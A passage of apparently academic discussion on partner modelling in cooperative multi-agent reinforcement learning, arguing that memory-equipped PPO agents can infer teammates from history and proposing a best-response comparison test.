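The models also do not require a separate component that predicts the teammate. The history already contains the evidence for the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a memory can learn to use it from rewards alone. According to *JAXAHT*, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) found that PPO agents with a memory do this when the task requires it. The PPO agent in the 2026 comparison had such a memory, so LIAM's and MeLIBA's results measure the value of training an agent to predict its teammate, not the value of knowing who the teammate is.

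The losses in Hanabi are mainly evidence against these training methods. All three agents could use the same history, so learning to predict the teammate probably interfered with learning to earn rewards. The in-context results are also evidence against learned approximations, most clearly in the kitchen where the trained agents did worse than random. In the four kitchens where the teammate largely determined the score, the test teammates are at least as likely to be the problem as the learned approximations.

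A more decisive test would compare the score of the best single policy for all the test teammates with the scores of the best responses to each of them. The difference is the most that any agent could gain by identifying its teammates, but it will look too small if the test underestimates the best-response scores.
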